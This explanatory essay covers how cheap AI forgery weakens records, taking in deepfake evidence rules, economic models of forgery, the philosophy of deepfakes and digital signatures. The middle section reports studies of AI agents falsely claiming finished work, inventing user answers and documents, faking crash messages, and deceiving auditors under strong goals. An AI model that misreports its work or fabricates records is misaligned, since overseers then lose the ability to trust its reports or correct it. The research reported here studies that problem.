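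The law professor Rebecca Delfino has argued for years that judges should decide whether disputed recordings are authentic. In Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, she says studies are beginning to show that jurors can't really detect deepfakes. In a revised proposal to the committee, Delfino (2025) adds that existing methods such as witness testimony and metadata checks may not be enough to detect AI manipulation.

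Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) presents a more basic criticism from three Florida State University scholars. They argue that the current rules assume people can tell genuine media from synthetic media well enough for the process to work, or can at least recognise when their judgement fails.

This criticism applies to judges as well as jurors. Capra expects judges to improve because they will see many disputed items, but the experiments on detecting AI images found that practice without instruction helped little or not at all. If the draft rule helps, it will probably be because it makes the party offering the record bring better evidence, such as the original file or a phone. Having a judge instead of a jury assess the same screenshot would help much less.

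### What the survey of judges can show

Both sides cite a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. The center surveyed federal trial judges in January 2026, and 931 replied, a response rate of 45%. Fifteen of them, or 1.6%, said that a party had challenged evidence in their court as a deepfake. Most of the 15 had seen one such challenge.

The committee relied partly on this result when it decided to wait. But the survey counted challenges, so it can't show how many forgeries went unnoticed. We would expect few challenges if forgeries were rare, but also if they were common and convincing. The survey covered photographs, video and audio, so it is even less informative about forged bank statements or receipts. It also covered only federal courts, and Brinsa mentions a Virginia state judge who called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images.

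Of the judges who had not encountered a challenge, about 82% would require some initial evidence before considering a claim of fabrication, as the draft does. A narrow majority thought the rules should change to address deepfakes.

The strongest practical argument for acting early is that changing a rule takes a long time. Furman told the committee in May that even if it published the draft that summer, the rule could not take effect before December 1, 2028. The committee decided to keep working on the wording so that it would have a rule ready if courts needed one. It postponed the publication decision by a year and planned to hear from technical experts and trial lawyers in the autumn.

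Those experts met the committee in Boston on October 15, 2026. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, said she did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images in the future. Brinsa notes that this is a prediction. Devin Norder of Meta said that people cannot distinguish the output of recent models from authentic media. Both work on labelling AI-generated content, so they know the subject well, but their employers have an interest in labels becoming the accepted solution.

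The committee had not approved the draft by then. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports concerns about the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. It says officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

### Proposed Rule 707 concerns a different problem

That project also includes proposed Rule 707, which covers openly acknowledged AI output. For example, a facial recognition program's match between two photographs may be authentic but wrong. Courts require expert witnesses to use reliable methods, and Rule 707 would apply similar requirements when a party offers AI output without an expert.

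Both draft rules could apply in one dispute. Rule 901(c) would apply to a claim that AI had fabricated a bank statement. If the challenger offered the jury a detection program's score for that statement, without an expert to explain it, Rule 707 would probably apply to the score. Detectors' accuracy varies so much between generators that a judge would have good reason to ask whether anyone had tested the program on similar documents.

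The committee published a version of Rule 707 in August 2025 and received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The revised draft refers to artificial intelligence instead and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. In May, the committee decided to seek more advice before publishing that draft.

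*Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from the group Lawyers for Civil Justice, asks whether opponents can properly test AI evidence at trial if there is no expert to cross-examine. A party can't question a program about how it reached a score, as it could a human expert.

### Canada's approach

The Canadian Judicial Council has issued non-binding guidance on how judges can apply existing legal principles to material that AI may have made, summarised in Lee (2026), *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*. These principles include authentication, reliability, the record of who has held an item, and the right to test evidence by cross-examination.

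Under the guidance, judges should consider the rest of the evidence when assessing a claim of fabrication. They shouldn't accept the claim merely because deepfakes exist, or dismiss it without consideration. In *R. v. Medow*, an Ontario court accepted that deepfake technology was improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

This approach resembles the first step of the American draft, but it has no special rule for generative AI and no fixed higher standard once a challenger has produced evidence. Judges therefore don't have to decide which tool made a forgery, but they get less direction about how much proof to demand. Canadian lawyers expect more deepfake evidence and more claims that genuine evidence is fake, according to Mach (2026), in *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada’s rules*.

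## Do AI agents give their overseers fabricated records?

People made the forgeries in the expense claims and court cases, but AI agents also sometimes invent records of their own work. In experiments, a broken tool or a missing document is enough to prompt this. The agent supplies these records itself, and its overseer often sees only a final report and some files. Agents make false statements about their work even more often, but there is much less evidence that they alter logs kept by someone else.

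### False statements, fabricated records and altered logs

Suppose an overseer asks an agent to test a program. The agent might make a false statement, writing "I ran the tests and they passed" without running them. It might also fabricate a record to support its claim, such as a file of made-up test results. Or it might alter a record it didn't make, such as the computer's log of what ran. An intact log can expose the false statement and the made-up file, but altering the log removes the evidence against both.

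The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Fortune about a user who gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, 80 files to check and fix (Nolan, 2026, *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*). The agent reported that all 80 were done, but it had opened only 11.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes an agent that fabricated a record of a user's answers. The agent was supposed to ask the user about a product's design and save the answers in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The question tool was broken and returned an empty answer sixteen times. The agent made up specific choices, filed them as the user's decisions, and admitted this only when the user asked where the answers had come from.

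An agent can also fabricate messages that look like log entries. According to *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026), a banking agent running on GPT-4o responded to a user's threats by inventing error messages, with memory addresses, to make the system appear to have crashed.

### The upward-deception experiment

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested whether agents would admit that something had stopped them from doing a task. "Upward" comes from research on organisations, where subordinates sometimes hide bad news from their superiors. They wrote 200 simple tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics, and made each one impossible to complete as asked. They removed wording that explicitly pressured the agent or warned it against fabrication.

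Their definition compares the agent's final report, $R_f$, with the full history of what it did, $\tau$. The function $\Phi$ is 1 if the user's goal $g$ appears to have been met and 0 if not. Upward deception occurs when

$$\Phi(R_f, g) > \Phi(\tau, g)$$

The definition covers reports that look like a success although the work failed. It doesn't depend on what the agent knew or wanted, so an honest mistake can satisfy it too.

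Eleven models took part, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 also judged whether each report disclosed the problem.

| Obstacle | What the agent did without disclosing it | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No working tool to read the attached file | Answered anyway | 62.5% | 27.5% (GPT-4.1), 97.5% (Kimi-k2) |
| The file lacked the necessary information | Answered anyway | 76.4% | 55% (Llama 3.1), 90% (Kimi-k2) |
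| The file was unreadable, but a similar one lay beside it | Used the similar file | 53.6% | 2.5% (Llama 3.1), 90% (GLM-4.5) |
| No download tool | Created a false copy of the document | 22.3% | 5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5), 42.5% (Kimi-k2) |
| The document did not exist online | Created a false copy of the document | 45.0% | 0% (GPT-5), 70% (DeepSeek-v3.1-terminus) |

The first two rows cover both guesses and simulated results, which the researchers didn't count separately. In the download tasks, agents didn't report the failed download in 72.1% of cases when they lacked the tool and in 60.7% when the document didn't exist. If a later question depended on the missing document, agents that had hidden the failure nearly always answered it without disclosing their source. Some wrote a false medical record or policy report, saved it under the requested name, and analysed it as if they had downloaded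 it.

A false copy counted only if neither the file nor the agent's report contained any hint that the copy was synthetic. GPT-5 also often wrote a substitute document, but it labelled it as a substitute, so the overseer would have known not to rely on it.

Many of the file-reading tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left little room to mention a broken tool. When Guo and colleagues dropped this requirement for three of the models with the highest rates of undisclosed failures, those rates fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. Some of the deception recorded in the table therefore resulted from following the format, but the models still failed to disclose the problem about half the time or more when they were free to explain it.

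Removing the follow-up task made agents somewhat more likely to admit a failed download, but didn't reduce the number of false copies. Telling agents not to guess or simulate, and to report anything that went wrong, cut the rate in the file-reading tasks from 64–83% to 25–50%.

In the 2026 version of the work, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Guo and colleagues added a tool solely for reporting failure. Undisclosed failures to read the attached file fell from 92.5% to 25%, and false copies of the nonexistent document fell from 62.5% to 27.5%. The tool made little difference when a similar file was available. Agents used that file without disclosing it in 45% of cases, down from 52.5%.

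### Newer models and everyday work

Models released several generations later still misreport their work even when nothing is broken. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, to review collections of files. Each collection was small enough for the model to handle at once. A file counted as opened if the agent retrieved even one line found nowhere else in the collection.

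Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. They falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%. Agents therefore made a false claim in 409 runs, while they opened every file in only 366. Even if they claimed a complete review in all 366, fewer than half of such claims would be true.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. However, Smyth and colleagues chose large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so such claims are probably less common in easier work.

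Data from real use suggest that serious cases are uncommon. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 coding sessions and reports severe overselling in 1.8% of those from a public data set. "Severe" includes invented results and milder false claims with serious consequences, such as untested code being put into live use. An AI judge and an AI verifier classified the sessions under strict rules meant to avoid false accusations, so the true rate could be higher.

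*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examined 20,574 sessions. Smyth and colleagues found that inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the episodes in which an agent departed from what its developer wanted, not 23% of all sessions. The method relies on developers' objections, so it would tend to miss false reports that developers believed.

### METR's collection of incidents

In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Most come from METR's own tests and from documents published by Anthropic. In 25, the agent knowingly exceeded its task and took steps to conceal something. In five, those steps could have fooled the user even on closer review. One agent reported measurements that it knew were fake or duplicated.

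None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from their transcripts or other logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. Smyth and colleagues note that METR has since found clear evidence of spoofed records in some agents' transcripts.

The collection can't show how common such behaviour is. METR chose the most interesting cases from its own tests and depended on companies to disclose most of the others. The collection is also least likely to include any agent that successfully erased its traces.

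### Why do agents fabricate?

Many researchers blame fabricated records on training that rewards the appearance of success. If a grader sees only the final report, a confident claim of completion may score higher than an honest account of partial work. Training then reinforces the claim whether or not the agent did the work. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI gave a similar explanation for its o3 model's false claims about its own actions.

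Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), calls the result "apparent-success-seeking". He suspects it comes from a jumble of habits that scored well in training, combined with motivated reasoning, rather than from a coherent hidden goal. When he asks an agent directly whether it followed all its instructions, it typically admits at once that it didn't. An agent intent on deceiving him would presumably keep lying, but the quick admission also suggests that the information was available to the agent when it wrote its report.

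Models from many companies behave alike, which fits this explanation, but none of these studies tested it by varying the training. OpenAI has tried rewarding models for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The GPT-5.6 models were released after that, yet when they left a review incomplete, their report was misleading 93.6% of the time. The training may not have generalized from impossible tasks to merely tedious ones.

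Ordinary error explains other cases better. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, made tools fail in nine ways. Agents stated a wrong answer as fact in 38.3% of runs when a tool was set to return incomplete but plausible data, and in 15.3% when it refused access. In one case, an agent received half the rows of a table and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue, which was actually $48,750. If an agent has no sign that rows are missing, reporting the wrong total is a mistake rather than a lie. Fabrication also rose by 8.3 percentage points when agents worked without step-by-step reasoning, which suggests that carelessness plays a part.

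A clear error message can greatly reduce fabrication. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had a model look up values with tools that never returned a usable one. Under their main prompt, the model gave no dishonest answers when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% of its answers were dishonest when the tool reported success with the value blacked out. Adding one sentence that required the model to first state whether the lookup had succeeded reduced the overall rate of dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.87%. These rates include answers that simply repeated a garbled or blacked-out value, which few overseers would believe.

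Much of the agents' behavior in the upward-deception experiment is hard to explain as a mistake, because the broken tools returned plain error messages. One agent's log read "Dose found: None", and the agent then gave the user a specific dose of a medicine. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) likewise finds that agents may claim success after a visible failure. The product-design case is similar, since the sixteen empty answers contained nothing the agent could misread.

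Some agents do reason explicitly before deceiving. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 reported a false value in 3% of runs when its instructions gave it a weak goal and in 21% when the goal was strong. With the strong goal, it typically reasoned about putting that goal first before deceiving, and in 18% of runs it maintained its false account during an audit. But the test gave GPT-5 a motive to deceive that ordinary file reviews don't provide.

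On this evidence, training is the most likely cause of agents' widespread false claims that they finished a task, and many wrong answers based on incomplete data come from errors the agents didn't notice. Agents also deceive deliberately, but the clearest examples come from tests that gave them a reason to.

### Why the overseer's problem is similar in each case

Researchers can prove that an agent's report is false when they have a full transcript or know that the requested document never existed. Proving intent is harder, because a model's written reasoning may not be what caused its action. An incomplete transcript can also mislead. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* warns that agents may make edits or use tools outside the chat log, so work that seems to be missing may have been done.

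An invented policy report may be a lie, a mistake or the result of a habit from training. The overseer sees the same false document in each case, and the agent may present it with the same confidence. To find out what happened, the overseer needs evidence the agent didn't write, such as a log the agent can't change or the actual state of the system it worked on.

Having a second AI check the first one's account only partly solves the problem. Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that AI reviewers sometimes believed write-ups of work an agent hadn't done, occasionally even when he had told them to look for that exact kind of cheating.

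The cause of a fabricated record matters more when the overseer chooses a remedy. Clear error messages and a requirement to report failures help an agent that would otherwise overlook a problem. They would do much less against an agent that intended to deceive, and such an agent would also have a reason to tamper with the log.

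## How much is a record worth once forging it is cheap?

Forged records reduce the value of genuine ones too, because an overseer who can't tell them apart has to treat them alike. The loss depends on how many dishonest suppliers can forge a convincing record and whether they would gain from doing so.

### The same receipt at two forging costs

Take 1,000 employees who each claim a business dinner. Suppose that 900 are honest and 100 are not, so before anyone looks at a receipt the odds that a claim is honest are 9 to 1. Among the honest employees, 95% can produce a matching receipt, and the rest have lost theirs. While forging takes skill and time, only 1% of the dishonest employees can produce one. The receipt's likelihood ratio is then 95, and the odds that an employee who hands one in is honest are

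$$9 \times \frac{0.95}{0.01} = 9 \times 95 = 855 \text{ to } 1$$

Counting heads gives the same answer, since 855 honest employees and one dishonest employee hand in receipts.

Now suppose that image generators let half of the dishonest employees produce a receipt. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.9:

$$9 \times \frac{0.95}{0.50} = 9 \times 1.9 \approx 17 \text{ to } 1$$

The same 855 honest employees hand in receipts, along with 50 dishonest ones. If the company pays everyone who has a receipt, the share of its payments that go to false claims rises from about 0.1% to 5.5%.

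The 17 to 1 odds that a claim is honest come mostly from the employees' general honesty. The receipt used to raise the probability that a claim was honest from 90% to 99.9%, and now raises it only to 94.5%. If half the claims were false to begin with, the same receipt would leave about a one in three chance that the claim was false.

A missing receipt also becomes less informative. A company that refused every claim without a receipt used to stop 99 of the 100 dishonest claims, but it also refused 45 honest ones. It still refuses those 45 honest claims but now stops only 50 dishonest ones. If every dishonest employee forged a receipt, the likelihood ratio would be 0.95, so having a receipt would be very slight evidence of dishonesty. The rule would then refuse only claims from honest employees who had lost their receipts.

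Overseers often respond to doubt by asking for a second document. Suppose the company also asks for a card statement, which anyone who can forge the receipt can forge just as easily. The same 50 dishonest employees pass. Even if every honest employee with a receipt also has a statement, the two documents together have a likelihood ratio of 1.9, the same as the receipt alone. Multiplying 1.9 by 1.9 to get 3.6 would be a mistake, because it assumes that a dishonest employee who has produced one document is no more likely than other dishonest employees to produce the other.

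These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured how many dishonest employees can produce a matching receipt. The starting odds of 9 to 1 could also fall if easy forgery tempts more employees to cheat. If the dishonest share rose from 10% to 20%, the starting odds would be 4 to 1, and a receipt would raise them only to 7.6 to 1.

### When does forging pay?

Let $V$ be the value of the claim, $c$ the cost of forging the record, $p$ the chance that the overseer catches the forgery, and $F$ the penalty. A forger who gets away with it gains $V$, and one who doesn't loses $F$. Both have already paid $c$. On average, forging therefore pays when

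$$(1-p)V - pF > c$$

Rearranging this gives the catch rate at which forging stops paying:

$$p^* = \frac{V-c}{V+F}$$

For a $60 claim, a $2,000 penalty and a forging cost near zero, $p^*$ is 60 / 2,060, or about 3%. If the time and effort needed to forge the record were worth more than $60, no checks would be necessary. The table applies the formula to other cases.

| Gain from the claim | Penalty | Catch rate needed if forging is free | Catch rate needed if forging costs $40 |
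|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $2,000 | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| $60 | $200 | 23% | 7.7% |
| $60 | None | 100% | 33% |
| $20,000 | $100,000 | 17% | 17% |
| $20,000 | $2,000 | 91% | 91% |

A forging cost of $40 matters a lot for small claims but hardly at all for large ones. Someone who hoped to gain $20,000 from a false bank statement could always afford to pay a skilled forger, so cheap forgery changes incentives most for small claims. That would fit the small sums on the AI-made receipts that AppZen caught.

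Catching 3% of forgeries takes little work if the check is good. An employer could do it by phoning the restaurant about a random 3% of receipts, if the answers were always correct. If the check exposed only half of the forgeries examined, the employer would need to check 6% of receipts.

False alarms matter more than the formula suggests, because a heavy penalty can also deter honest people. Suppose the company screens every receipt with software that wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones, and fines everyone it flags $2,000. An honest employee with a $60 claim would lose $43 on average by submitting it (0.95 × $60 − 0.05 × $2,000). So the company should impose the penalty only after confirming the forgery some other way.

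The employer also has to keep checking when the checks find nothing. If each check costs $5, examining all 905 receipts in the example costs $4,525, which is more than the $3,000 lost to the 50 false claims. Randomly checking 4% of receipts would cost about $180 and, if employees respond as the formula predicts, would deter nearly all the false claims. But if each forgery caught saves $60, the checks recover their cost that way only when at least one receipt in twelve is forged. A manager who judged the checks by what they caught would cancel them once they had worked, and employees who expected this would start forging again.

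The calculation assumes that suppliers care about the average financial result, know roughly how likely they are to get caught, and can't predict which claims the overseer will check. Many people wouldn't forge a receipt even if it paid, and some forge more than the calculation predicts because they believe nobody ever checks. If a company automatically approves every claim below $75, $p$ is zero for a $60 receipt, however thoroughly it checks larger claims.

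Deterrence fails if the overseer can't punish the supplier. An anonymous account holder, a bankrupt borrower or an applicant in another country may have nothing to lose, in which case $F$ is zero. If forging is also free, it is worthwhile unless the overseer catches every forgery. An AI agent has no wages or reputation at stake. Its developer can penalise fabrication during training, but a threatened penalty won't stop an agent that invents a result out of habit or carelessness.

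### What economists have assumed about forging

Economists have studied evidence from self-interested suppliers since at least the 1970s. Their conclusions differ largely because they assumed different things about whether a supplier can lie and how difficult or risky lying is.

The most optimistic result assumes that nobody can forge the evidence. In one model in *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), a salesman can withhold information about a product, and buyers assume that anything he withholds is unfavourable. Sanford Grossman published a similar argument the same year. Suppose four loan applicants earn $20,000, $40,000, $60,000 and $80,000. If none of them shows a payslip, the lender can only assume the average, $50,000, so the top earner gains by showing hers. The average of the remaining three is $40,000, so the applicant on $60,000 shows his too. The average of the last two is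 $30,000, so the applicant on $40,000 also gains by showing a payslip. The lender can then infer that the last applicant, who shows nothing, earns $20,000.

The lender learns everyone's income without checking anything, but only because a payslip can't be false. If forging is free and carries no risk, all four applicants can submit payslips for $80,000. The lender then goes back to assuming that each applicant earns $50,000, and the top earner loses out because she can no longer prove that she earns more. Not submitting a payslip also stops being a sign of low income, because low earners can submit forged ones.

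Townsend (1979), in *Optimal contracts and competitive markets*, assumed almost the opposite, that people can lie for free but the other party can pay to learn the truth. Investigating everyone would be wasteful, so in the best-known application, the lender audits only borrowers who say they can't repay the agreed amount. A borrower who has the money then gains nothing by pretending he doesn't.

Cheaper forgery does no harm in Townsend's model, because borrowers could already say anything they liked and the audit establishes the facts regardless. But reading a PDF that the borrower supplied isn't verification in Townsend's sense, so an auditor who relies on forgeable documents is paying for another unverified statement.

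Some models fall between these extremes, with falsification possible but costly. *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) studies two parties who share a risk. Both can see the outcome, but one can falsify it. For example, a farmer might agree to pay an insurer more after a good harvest and less after a bad one, which gives him a reason to make a good harvest look bad. If hiding a dollar's worth of grain costs him 20 cents, he does better by hiding it whenever the contract takes more than 20 cents of each extra dollar. Among contracts that give him no reason to falsify, the best one charges the same amount across the worst harvests. Above that range, the payment rises by less than a dollar for each extra dollar of harvest.

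As falsification gets easier, the payment has to depend less on the apparent harvest, so the farmer bears more of the risk. Employers sometimes do something similar when they replace receipts with a fixed daily meal allowance. The allowance overpays people who eat cheaply and underpays others, but it gives nobody a reason to change $34 to $84 on a receipt. Lacker and Weinberg also found that the best contract may allow some falsification, presumably because preventing all of it can cost more than it saves.

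*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) models a supplier who wants to appear better than he is but loses something by misrepresenting himself. Almost everyone exaggerates, but the overseer expects this and can correct for it. If every applicant inflated his income by 10%, a lender would read $66,000 as $60,000 and would not be deceived. Records can therefore remain useful even when falsification is widespread. The correction fails near the top of the scale, where applicants with different incomes all make the highest claims, and Kartik finds some of this bunching however large the loss from lying is. The correction also hurts honest applicants, since one who truthfully reported $60,000 would appear to earn about $54,500.

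In this model, how much the overseer learns depends on how much applicants lose by lying. If they lost nothing by lying and all wanted the largest possible loan, they would all claim the top income, and the overseer would learn nothing from their claims.

In the last model, an overseer designs a test knowing that people will try to cheat. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) finds that the best test sets a stricter standard than the overseer needs. Suppose a lender wants borrowers who earn at least $50,000. It might require $60,000 on paper, knowing that applicants who earn $55,000 will exaggerate a little and pass. An applicant who earns $40,000 would have to exaggerate much more. The lender also approves some applicants who fall short of $60,000, so that they have less to gain from falsely claiming it.

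I doubt a bank would openly adopt a rule that rewards qualified applicants for lying. The model also works only if falsification is hard or risky enough to deter the applicants the lender wants to exclude. In my example, it deters them because a large exaggeration is harder or riskier than a small one, which was plausible when a bigger lie took more elaborate preparation. But a coding agent can change a salary to $60,000 as easily from $40,000 as from $55,000. With AI tools, the effort of forging no longer grows much with the size of the lie, so only the risk of exposure can still deter large lies more than small ones. The lender can raise that risk by checking the stated salary, but not by requiring a higher salary on the payslip.

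### Do fakes spoil genuine recordings?

Philosophers have discussed the same problem mainly for videos. According to Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), Don Fallis of Northeastern University argues that people trust videos partly because faking them has been slow and expensive, and that cheap deepfakes will make videos carry less information.

Fallis measures this information with the likelihood ratio. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, explains the idea using Fallis's snake comparison. Coral snakes are venomous, and some harmless king snakes have similar colouring. The more king snakes there are in an area, the less a predator can infer from the colouring, even though the coral snakes haven't changed. Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, give the example of a video of a politician committing a crime. If deepfakes reduce the probability that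 such a video is true from 0.9 to 0.5, the video would no longer provide any evidence to a viewer who was undecided beforehand.

Harris adds that fakes can do damage if they probably exist in the environment, even if none are actually present. Similarly, if a dishonest employee could easily have forged a receipt, a clerk has weak evidence for each claim, even if every receipt in the file is genuine.

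Fallis thinks the loss is a matter of degree, but Rini thinks recordings could lose their special status altogether. She describes seeing an 1857 painting of a Sicilian temple that didn't match her memory of the place. A photograph showed that the painter had depicted the temple from an angle that doesn't exist. The painting was a kind of testimony, only as reliable as the person who made it, whereas she could treat the photograph almost as if she were looking at the temple. If people came to view recordings as they view paintings, a recording would be just one more person's account and could no longer settle a dispute between witnesses.

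Rini expects this to happen through what she calls backstop crises, in which people turn to a recording to settle a question and find they can reasonably doubt it. When a 1972 tape showed that President Nixon had ordered interference in the Watergate investigation, he couldn't plausibly have blamed voice-cloning software, as a politician today could. After enough such disputes, Rini argues, people would have less reason to speak carefully, because they could dismiss any recording that contradicted them.

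She considers the objection that people have lived with Photoshop for decades without such a collapse. She replies, in part, that machine learning lets a forger respond quickly to a challenge. Producing a second recording was good evidence that the first was real when the second was hard to fake. The card statement in the expense example loses its value as evidence for the same reason.

Habgood-Coote holds that trust in recordings has always rested on social practices, and he rejects Rini's contrast between relying on a recording and relying on people. He compares recordings to instruments. Someone who reads a thermometer depends on the people who designed, made and maintained it, even without knowing who they were. Likewise, a viewer depends on many people following the rules for making, editing and distributing videos. Deepfakes add violations to a practice that already has plenty, so trust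 should fall but not change in kind. If that many fakes could stop people from gaining knowledge from recordings, he argues, the widespread manipulation of earlier photographs would have done so too.

He also questions whether society needs recordings as a foundation. Perhaps people already check different sources of testimony against one another, so losing one would be less of a disaster. This is reassuring for an overseer who can compare the restaurant's account with the bank's and the employee's, but less so when all three arrive as files from the employee.

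Atencia-Linares and Artiga accept that deepfakes reduce the information in images but deny that the threat is serious. They draw on biologists' explanations of why animal signals stay mostly honest although some animals cheat. One reason is that the sender and receiver may want the same thing, as parent birds and their chicks both want hungry chicks to eat. A signal can also be physically hard to fake. Some spiders compete for webs by vibrating them, and a light spider can't easily shake a web like a heavy one. Cheating may also leave an animal worse off than honesty would, and other animals may punish cheats. They argue that photographs have similar protections, including the skill that a convincing fake requires and the sanctions that journalists and scientists face for manipulation.

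These protections are weaker for receipts than for photographs in general. Honest employees and their employer both want receipts to be reliable, but a dishonest employee doesn't. Nothing physical now prevents someone from making a false image of a receipt. Atencia-Linares and Artiga could reasonably say in 2022 that making a convincing fake took far more skill than pressing a camera button, but inpainting has since made receipts easy to alter. Of the four protections, only punishment still does much to restrain a dishonest claimant, and its strength depends on how likely the overseer is to catch a forgery.

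Atencia-Linares and Artiga also point out that forgers need people to keep trusting images. That is true of forgers as a group, but a single employee who fakes a $60 receipt keeps the $60 and does almost no damage to the general credibility of receipts. Forgers would therefore have little reason to hold back before overseers stopped believing receipts.

A record can remain good enough for one decision after it has become useless for another. They point out that a bee may sensibly keep visiting flowers when many are fakes without pollen, as long as it loses little on a wasted visit. An employer can likewise go on paying $60 claims at odds of 17 to 1. The same odds might be disastrous for a lender. If a good loan earns $1,000 and a fraudulent one loses $20,000, seventeen good loans earn $17,000, which doesn't cover one fraud. At 855 to 1, the lender would make a large profit.

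For receipts and bank statements, Fallis's and Habgood-Coote's views are fairly compatible. The social restraints that Habgood-Coote emphasises help determine how often someone with a false claim produces a supporting record, which is the denominator of Fallis's ratio. Rini's more drastic change would occur where those restraints are weak, because a record would add little to the word of the person supplying it.

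### The liar's dividend

Easy forgery also helps guilty people who face genuine evidence. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this benefit the "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes* (2019). Suppose an employer thinks it equally likely that a manager did or didn't send threatening messages, then receives a screenshot of them. If screenshots are hard to forge and this one has a likelihood ratio of 95, the probability that he sent the messages rises to 99%. If forgery is easy and the ratio is 1.9, it rises only to 66%. If he did send them and the screenshot is genuine, he still benefits because someone could have forged it.

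Public warnings can increase the liar's dividend. Chesney and Citron, quoted in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, predict that "a skeptical public will be primed to doubt the authenticity" of real recordings. Mistaken doubt can have serious consequences. In late 2018, President Ali Bongo of Gabon appeared in a video after a stroke had kept him out of public view for months. Some opponents claimed the video was a deepfake and that he was dead. He later reappeared, but Rini reports that the accusation contributed to a failed coup.

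Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran the best-known experiments on the liar's dividend, five studies with more than 15,000 American adults, and summarise the results in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* (2024). Participants learned about real scandals involving politicians. Some then read a statement in which the politician falsely called the story fake, while others read an apology or a simple denial, or saw no response. In one version of the false claim, the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true any more. In the other, the politician accused political opponents of an attack and appealed to supporters for loyalty.

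When participants read about the scandal in text, both versions of the "fake news" claim increased support for the politician more than saying nothing did. They also worked better than an apology and at least as well as a simple denial. EGAP's *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability* reports that support rose even among voters from the other party. In another experiment, fact-checking eliminated the gain.

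The results were different for the roughly 3,500 participants in two of the studies who watched video of the scandal. The claim that nobody can know what is true didn't help the politician, though the appeal to supporters had some effect in one of the two studies. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) call the video results inconclusive. They also question the assumption Schiff and colleagues used to explain the weaker effect, that people readily believe what they see. People may also become less ready to believe video as they get used to good fakes.

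The difference might arise because readers of a text report have only the journalist's word, whereas viewers can examine the footage. If so, it's unclear which result applies to a screenshot or a bank statement. Overseers look at the record directly, as viewers do, but it is mostly text, and many of them now know that such images are easy to make. None of the five studies tested such documents.

In the experiments, the false claims increased support for the politician but didn't consistently reduce belief in the scandal or trust in the media. Some participants may have still believed the story and liked the politician's defiance. An auditor has to decide what happened, so these results don't show how often a false claim of forgery would change an auditor's mind.

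An overseer can limit the liar's dividend by asking how much a denial is worth as evidence. An innocent manager would call the screenshot fake, but so would most guilty ones. If all innocent managers and 95% of guilty ones would deny it, the denial lowers the odds of guilt only from 1.9 to 1 to about 1.8 to 1. The case is weak almost entirely because the screenshot is weak evidence, which would be true even if the manager had said nothing. A phone company's record showing that his number was inactive that day would be a much better reason to doubt the screenshot, as long as the employer got the record from the phone company.

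## Can signatures, origin metadata and watermarks show where a record came from?

A digital signature can show that a bank issued a statement and that nobody has altered the file since, even if a lender gets it from a borrower with a reason to alter it. Signed origin metadata offers a similar but less dependable check for photographs, and a hidden watermark can show that a picture came from certain AI generators. Many genuine records carry none of these, so an overseer usually learns much more from finding one than from its absence.

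### How a bank signs a statement

Suppose a bank issues a PDF statement with a balance of $4,200, and the customer forwards it to a lender. Before releasing the file, the bank uses software to calculate the file's cryptographic hash, a short code of the kind lawyers use to compare copies. No one has a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

The software then uses the bank's secret key to turn the hash into a signature, which it stores inside the PDF. When the lender opens the file, the PDF viewer recalculates the hash and uses the bank's public key to check that the signature matches the hash. The bank can give the public key to anyone, because that key can be used to check signatures but not to make them.

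A toy version of RSA, a widely used signature method, makes this easier to follow. The bank publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. If the statement's hash is 4, the bank raises 4 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

$$4^7 \bmod 33 = 16$$

The signature is 16. The lender's viewer needs only the published numbers to recover the hash:

$$16^3 \bmod 33 = 4$$

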